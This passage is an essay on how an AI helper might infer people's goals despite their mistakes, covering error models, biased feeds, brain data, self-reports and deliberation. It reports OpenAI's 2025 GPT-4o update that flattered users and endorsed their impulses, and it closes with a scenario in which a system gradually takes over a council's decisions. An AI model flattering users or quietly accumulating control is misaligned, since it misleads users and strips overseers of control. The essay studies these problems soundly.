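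Lowering the temperature is therefore a small error model. It treats rare moves as slips and common moves as what the players were aiming for. It takes one number to state, and it lifted a program up to 500 points above the players it learned from. This counts against the idea that a useful error model must be nearly as long as a complete description of behaviour. Much of the gain came from a few positions, presumably those where individual players blundered in different ways. Lower temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

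The trick relies on most people getting each position right, or at least on their mistakes being scattered. Picking the most likely move amounts to holding a vote among the players. Suppose that a position offers one good move and one tempting bad one, and that the players choose independently. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

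The table gives this probability for larger groups, and for a position that fools most players.

| Chance that one player is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

When most players share a mistake, adding voters makes a majority vote more likely to repeat it. Setting a model's temperature near zero has the same effect, because the model then always picks the most common choice. If nine students in ten start their papers too late, a model that copies them exactly will start one paper in ten on time. With its temperature near zero, it will never start on time, which makes it worse than the students it learned from.

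Shared weaknesses may also explain why the third chess program failed to improve. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group that included stronger players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 with noise added, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. They also say that their results are no evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond the reach of a human expert. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes removing noise from two other ways that a model can surpass its sources, skill selection and skill generalisation. The researchers studied these with simulated experts whose knowledge they had set themselves, so it was again clear what counted as doing better.

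Baseball umpires share an error that we can recognise only because the rule book sets a standard. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes how umpires judge whether a pitch passed through the strike zone. The rule book defines the zone as a rectangle, but the zone that umpires actually call is a shorter, wider oval. A program trained on their calls would learn the oval, and a vote among the umpires would also produce an oval.

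### Pantries, X-rays and feeds

Most systems that predict people have no known set of rules to rely on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a task an inversion problem when its real goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's crew can turn echo return times into distances only because physicists know how sound travels through water. Recording more echoes would not replace that knowledge.

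Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has always bought a few small bags and no large ones. The pantry records that he eats whatever Doritos are there, so it orders large bags, then more of them, and he eats those too. Its predictions are excellent, yet he ends up unsure whether he would pay to keep it. Records of what he eats would never reveal the problem, but his own complaint does, and a record of how he shopped before the pantry arrived might.

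The same difficulty arises when developers automate expert judgement. Programs that read X-rays usually learn from radiologists' diagnoses, and studies suggest that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no such program that allows for tiredness, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. To discover the pattern, researchers needed the time of each reading and an independent way to check the diagnosis. A vote among several radiologists would probably remove many mistakes due to tiredness, since the radiologists are unlikely to all make the same one. Emma Pierson and colleagues found that clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients, and a vote would do less to correct that error. Patients' own reports of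 pain helped to expose it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe Amanda Agan and colleagues' audit of Facebook's feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends systematically lower for white users and higher for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts much lower for Hindu users. Yet when Agan's team asked people how much they wanted to see particular posts, people valued both groups' posts about equally.

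The audit has some evidence against the objection that it is the survey answers that mislead, because few people want to look prejudiced to a researcher. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which relies on choices that people make more slowly, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to make people's choices more biased. This is decent evidence that haste produces the difference. It doesn't by itself show that the slower choice is the better guide. Kleinberg and Mullainathan openly assume that it is, by defining preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately.

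In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with users' stated preferences more directly. They asked users about tweets that the ranking had picked and about the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose for them. The researchers also explored ranking by stated preference, which reduced the anger but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Some of them might regard that as a mistake too if they thought about it.

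In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They used an economic model and a randomised experiment in which some people could limit their own future screen time, and those people's use fell substantially. Besides usage itself, their evidence was partly another choice, the decision to set limits in advance. To reach the 31% estimate, the economists had to assume that the limits reflected what people wanted better than their scrolling did. Most people would assume the same. But someone who enjoys every minute online and sets limits out of misplaced guilt could leave the same records.

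Search engines offer a more encouraging example. People tend to click on the first results partly because they come first. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking people's eye movements, and engineers could then give less weight to clicks at the top of the page. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that this improved search rankings even though nobody had worked out everything a searcher wants.

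In April 2025 OpenAI ran into the problem with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It released an update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. In trials, a small number of users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial results. It later promised that impressions like theirs could block a release even when the measurements look good.

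## Evidence other than choices

Some of OpenAI's testers noticed a fault in GPT-4o that users' ratings had not revealed. A helper might likewise learn what counts as a mistake from evidence other than the person's choices. It could study the person's brain, ask people who were watching, question the person afterwards, or give them longer to think.

### Desires that never reach action

A reader of Christiano's essay imagined someone with two desires, X and Y, and a fault between her desires and her actions that stops her from ever acting on Y or mentioning it. Even Christiano's complete lookup table would contain no trace of Y, but a good enough study of her brain might find it. The reader thought that people are a little like this, because we have filters that stop us from acting on certain desires or talking about them.

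Another reader suspected that a desire nobody acts on is usually a pretence. That seems right about a man who tells everyone he wants to learn Greek and never opens the textbook. But Y can't be pretending in that way, since she never tells anyone about her desire. A more realistic case is a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality, who has never acted on his attraction to men or admitted it. The complete table would probably reveal the attraction, because it would include what he would do somewhere safe. A helper with only an ordinary record of his life might take him for a contented bachelor, and brain data could correct that mistake.

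Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about what a policy reveals, so it does not rule out learning someone's goals from their brain. But a researcher would still have to decide which of the many processes in a brain count as goals.

### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists have found at least two cases in which animals' pursuit of food seems not to match their enjoyment of it. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. Yet when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips, as healthy rats and human babies do at a sweet taste. Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mice with a mutation that gave them extra dopamine. These mice ran more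 directly to a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

Berridge and Robinson call the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure the reward gives "liking". They think addictive drugs can make the wanting system lastingly oversensitive, so people crave a drug they hardly enjoy any more.

Brain measurements could provide information that choices don't, because two people who make the same choices may differ in how much they want and enjoy what they choose. For example, a man might eat fruit every morning and cake every evening. If his brain showed a strong pull towards cake but little pleasure from eating it, we would have some reason to think that he gives in to temptation, whereas a great deal of pleasure would suggest that he is content.

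The evidence is harder to use when both systems are working and the person also has plans. A climber on a freezing ridge may get no pleasure from the next step and feel no pull towards it, while doing what he cares about most. A helper that treated liking as his goal would take him off the ridge and stop him doing it. The helper would be assuming hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing worth having, which philosophers have disputed for more than two thousand years and which brain scans cannot settle.

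Knowing what caused a desire does not show whether it is a goal or an error either. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. Of those taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, 17% had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the others. A doctor will reasonably treat a patient's new passion for slot machines as a side effect. But if the same drug also restores the patient's energy to see friends, the doctor will not treat that as a side effect to be cured. The doctor is relying on a view about which desires are good for the patient, or which ones the patient would endorse.

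### Naming the parts of a mind

A reader of Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. Armstrong answered in a follow-up post by distinguishing three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is enough to predict everything the agent does. White-box knowledge adds the agent's program, including which modules it contains and which of them send information to which. Structured white-box knowledge adds what the modules are, for instance that one holds beliefs and another preferences.

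Better scanners could take us from the first level to the second, but they could not by themselves take us to the third. Suppose observations flow into two modules, both of which feed another module that picks an action. We could call the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or swap the names, without changing the wiring diagram.

Armstrong suggests ruling out bad labels with further assumptions. For example, we could assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Each assumption helps, but none is safe to rely on alone. A woman's belief that Paris is in France may outlast every preference she has, so if we went by speed of change, we would wrongly label it a preference. All of these assumptions are normative, because they come from our understanding of people and not from the scan.

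There may also be no preference module to label. One reader suggested that preferences could be something onlookers calculate from many parts of a brain, without the brain itself calculating them. Another thought that any good account of behaviour would have to include preferences, and gave an example from ice hockey. When the teams change ends for the second period, every player starts skating the other way, and it is much simpler to say that each team wants to score in the other's goal than to describe two unrelated patterns of skating. Armstrong replied that the simplest way to divide up a mind may not separate preferences from everything else, but he thought this was worth investigating empirically. The hockey example shows why a predictor would represent goals that people pursue competently. It helps less with a player who keeps missing, since "he wants to score and shoots badly" and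 "he wants to hit the post" are about equally short.

### People who agree about a mistake

People judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. A helper might be able to use the same assumptions.

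Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tried to find out what the assumptions are. They showed people animations of an agent in a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. The animation paused at intervals for viewers to guess which gem the agent was after, and better guesses were paid more. In one animation, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and got stuck at the second.

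Viewers recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never get there. An observer who relied on the Boltzmann formula became less confident in the red gem at that moment, and favoured a yellow one that the agent could reach without a key. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the gems are equally likely goals, that a short-sighted agent opens the door half the time if it wants the red gem, and that it opens the door 5% of the time if it wants either of the others. The probability that it wants the red gem is then

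$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.05+0.05} \approx 83\%$$

If the observer thinks the agent plans perfectly and opens the door only by a slip, which happens 5% of the time regardless of what the agent wants, the probability stays at a third.

Alanqary and colleagues built a model observer that allows for an agent planning only a few steps ahead, carrying out a step wrongly, or briefly confusing its goal with a similar one. They tested the last kind of mistake in a second experiment, where an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", viewers thought it was trying to spell "pear", while the Boltzmann observer rated "reap" more likely because it took fewer moves from there. The new model's estimates correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than any simpler model's. The samples were small (18 and 27 people after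 exclusions), and the researchers had tuned the model to fit, though it also did well under most other settings.

The researchers then asked some viewers directly whether the agent had made a mistake. When it had, 81% noticed in the maze task and 70% in the blocks task, but people correctly identified slips of execution only 20% of the time. So people can allow for an error when they infer a goal, even if they can't name the error. This is a reason to copy human judgement instead of asking people to write it down, which Christiano thought was so hard.

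However, the researchers helped the viewers considerably by giving them a list of possible goals that did not include getting stuck. The viewers only had to decide which sensible goal the agent had tried and failed to achieve. Someone trying to explain why a student finishes every paper late has no such list.

### Expecting people to be rational

People allow for mistakes in a maze, but in other tasks they seem to expect very few. Alan Jern and colleagues (2017) asked people to rank 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumed nearly rational choosers. The two findings are compatible if people assume competence and consider mistakes only when they see somebody get stuck,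 which didn't happen in the sweets task.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found the same expectation in language models. They asked several models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what the humans had done.

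The models also did the task with the sweets, and GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a helper's judgement by asking human observers. If the helper and the observers overestimate human rationality in the same way, the observers will approve of inferences that treat people's mistakes as preferences.

Some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 may come from people's preferences rather than their mistakes. A woman who takes $5 for certain over an even chance of $11 gives up 50 cents of expected value, but she may simply dislike risk. The models predicted people badly, but the experiment does not show how often those people were wrong.

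The models in that study date from 2024. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer models on a number-guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick at random, the best guess is about 33. If the others have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and repeating this step leads perfect reasoners to 0. The models tended to assume that their human opponents would take more of these steps than they did, and HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost as a result. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

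For later models the evidence is less direct. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) tested GPT-5 with a story in which a character puts an object away and someone else moves it while she is out. GPT-5 was practically certain that she would look where she had left it. People who know where the object has gone tend to be less sure, because their own knowledge affects their judgment of what she knows. GPT-5 gave the better answer about what she believes, but it allowed almost no chance that she would do anything odd, and it lacked a bias that it would need to anticipate in human observers.

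Other studies measure how models choose for themselves. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models follow expected value more consistently. Most older models could also calculate it, but they gave more weight to the story around the numbers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. These results don't show what the models expect of people, since a model could maximise expected value and still predict that people won't. Nobody seems to have repeated Liu and colleagues' prediction test on the leading models of 2026. Models without special training probably still expect people to be more rational than they are,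 but Centaur's success at predicting human choices suggests that training on the right data can remove this tendency.

### A few labelled examples

Armstrong proposes telling a machine what some mistakes look like. Programmers would label a few cases, such as an instance of anchoring, and add general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational and often fail to think of actions they have never seen. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, these labels give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is, which lets it learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels.

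Without the key, that writing is more behaviour, and a confession of weakness may be only something the writer liked to type. In the pessimistic scenario, a few labels don't help enough, because preferences and biases are too entangled. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. A machine that learned from examples of anchoring might therefore classify some tastes as biases. Greater intelligence would not fix this, just as it would not help a program learn to recognise cats from wrongly labelled photographs.

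The machine also could not easily copy the part of the brain that people use to understand each other. To find that part, it would first need a way to recognise what counts as understanding a person.

Armstrong wrote this in 2020, and results from language models since then partly support the optimists. The model that Horter and colleagues used as a judge recognised some kinds of bias well. It did badly on others, as the pessimist would expect. A model that has learned from human writing what people call a mistake will also have learned their blind spots.

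*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a more elaborate plan of Armstrong's, which starts from fragments of preference. The machine collects simple comparisons, each tied to the person's mental picture of the situation, then sorts them by level and combines them from the top down. A smoker may prefer a cigarette to no cigarette but, at a higher level, prefer not to be someone who craves them. Starting at the top favours the second preference, as most smokers would probably like. But the gay man who has learned to be ashamed of himself may also wish, at the higher level, that he had different desires, and the same rule would then favour his shame.

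### Asking the person

The simplest way to find out whether someone made a mistake is to ask them. Answers to questions are part of a person's policy, so the no-free-lunch theorem still applies to them, but they may make the necessary assumptions easier to accept. A reader of Armstrong's post proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone's preferences should be the same in both cases, but many biases differ. For instance, people discount the future less when they say what they prefer than when they act. So where action and approval disagree, one of them must be biased.

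The difficulty is to tell which. Let v be how much more cake is really worth to a man than fruit, and suppose that biases shift what he does and what he approves of:

$$\text{action} = v + b_1, \qquad \text{approval} = v + b_2$$

If his behaviour suggests that cake is worth 1 more than fruit and his approval suggests that it is worth 1 less, then b₁ − b₂ = 2. The subtraction removes v, the value we wanted to know. His actions may be biased by 2, in which case he really prefers fruit, or his approval may be biased by −2 because he feels he ought to prefer fruit, in which case he really prefers cake. The reader accepted that a machine would still need labels, but hoped that it would need fewer.

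There is much evidence that approval has biases of its own. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's statements about their values can depend on the order of the questions, citing Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig (1983). The best-known example is an American survey from 1948. When interviewers asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters and let them report as they saw fit, 36% said yes. When they first asked whether communist countries should do the same for American reporters, 73% said yes to the question about communist reporters. Armstrong and Mindermann call such differences trivial, but this one may not be. The first question reminded people of a principle of fairness that most of them held, so the second group may have given the more considered answer, though the survey could not establish that.

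People are also poor at seeing their own biases. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) measured how strongly people believe they are less biased than others. Those who believed it most strongly took less notice of advice and gained less from training to reduce bias. So the people whose mistakes most need correcting may be the worst at reporting them.

People who correct a choice afterwards have the advantage of knowing how it turned out. The pantry's owner could not have complained about the large bags of Doritos before he had eaten them. But their memory of the choice may be unreliable. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most failed to notice, and many explained why they had picked a face that they had in fact rejected.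 Knowing the outcome can also bias people's judgement. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) found that people thought worse of a surgeon's decision to operate if the patient had died, even though the surgeon had known the same facts either way. A helper that learned from such judgements would treat decisions that turned out badly through bad luck as bad decisions.

Sometimes the person has no finished answer to report. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) starts from the finding that people construct their goals partly while others are asking about them, and proposes that a machine keep a changing list of possible goals during a conversation. This suits someone planning a holiday who hasn't thought about it much. But the questions then help shape the goals, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a little training changed the ratings people gave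 in a game.

### Letting people think it over

Christiano suggested using the human policy to guide a process of deliberation, and letting the result define what the person values. He preferred this to looking for a hidden goal. With the lookup table, one could work out what the student would say after a month in a quiet room with every relevant fact, or after discussing her life with a thousand copies of herself. If she concluded that she wanted to finish her papers on time, a helper would act on that.

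Simulating the student requires only a good prediction of what she would think and say next, and machine learning is good at prediction. Finding her hidden goal would also require separating her goals from her errors, which can't be done by predictive accuracy alone. The simulated student would also find some of her errors herself, as people do when they sleep on a decision. Another reader of the essay described a similar plan, in which people receive more and more information and time, and an AI system works out what conclusions they are moving towards. This reader was unsure whether the result would solve the easy goal inference problem, but thought that it might well be what we need.

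However, the prediction would have to reach far beyond any data. No one has watched a person think for a thousand years, so nobody could check whether the simulated student had become wiser or gone mad. Somebody must also choose the conditions she thinks under, such as whether she starts from her mood on the night of the deadline or the morning after, and whether she may hear from a brilliant speaker who is wrong. Those choices require deciding which conditions lead people astray, which is part of the error model.

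The answers matter if different procedures lead to different conclusions. Suppose a woman's support for a policy is measured from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. A good argument in favour moves her halfway from her current position to 1, and a good argument against moves her halfway to 0. If she hears the favourable argument first, she ends at 0.375, and if she hears it second, she ends at 0.625. If the two arguments keep alternating, she eventually swings between one third and two thirds, and her conclusion depends on when somebody stops her. A sensible person would notice the pattern and weigh the arguments side by side, so the example understates how well people deliberate, but by how much is an empirical question.

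David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) brought together small groups of residents from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) gave about 500 voters from across the United States balanced briefings and had them talk in mixed groups with moderators. On many of the most divisive questions, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. Most of us would trust the second procedure more, but that is because we already think that hearing only one's own side leads to error.

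These discussions lasted days at most, so they tell us little about what views people would hold after years of reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann are pessimistic about reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's idea of adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about cases until they fit together. They object that all such proposals have been underdefined and disputed. Christiano could answer that he asked only for a reasonable approximation to what someone wants. If the student would endorse finishing on time after nearly any decent process of reflection, it doesn't matter much which one the helper uses.

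### Avoiding only the disasters

The reader who proposed extrapolating people's reflections also suggested that a system need not model all of someone's values, as long as it models the ones that bear on catastrophe or on people losing control over their future. It might be unable to predict whether they would like a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta. But a fairly simple description of a few human limitations might remove most of the danger.

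This is a strong reply to the claim that an error model must be as complicated as a person. Nearly everyone agrees that a helper poisoning the water supply would be a disaster, and we don't need to know how anchoring differs between chocolate and wine to say so. Disagreements about the student's deadline or the man's cake can also stay unresolved, because sending her a reminder or leaving him alone in his kitchen wouldn't be a catastrophe under any interpretation.

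The reply still needs normative assumptions, though they can be stated briefly. A cautious helper could refuse any action that would be disastrous on some plausible reading of what people want. But if it counted every reading as plausible, it would have to refuse every action, and even inaction would be disastrous on the reading that people long to be rescued from their present lives. Someone therefore has to exclude the strange readings first. Assuming that people mostly want to stay alive, and mostly choose what is better for them, would exclude many of these readings.

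Loss of control is harder to define than poisoning. Another reader of Christiano's essay suggested that where a preference is unclear, the system should by default preserve the person's agency, even if this means satisfying their other wishes somewhat less. But people give up options for good reasons. A smoker throws away his cigarettes, and an elderly woman asks her daughter to manage her bank account. If she asks a machine instead, a helper has to decide whether she is exercising her agency or losing it. If the machine talked her into it, we would want to know whether it gave her good reasons or took advantage of her tiredness, which requires distinguishing good reasoning from a mistake.

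Designers could require the system to explain every important step and wait for approval. That would guard against people's inability to foresee the results of complicated plans, but people also overestimate how well they understand explanations. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and their ratings fell once they had to explain how the devices worked. The system could ask people to explain its plans back to it, which would catch some of these errors but be much slower.

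The approach works worst when people lose power gradually. Suppose a town council lets a system time its traffic lights, then plan its bus routes, then draft its budget. Each step works well, and the councillors understand each one fairly well when they approve it. After twenty years, none of them could run the town without the system. Each decision may have been good, or the councillors may have made a large mistake by never considering the steps together. A system meant only to avoid disempowering people would have to determine which of these was true.
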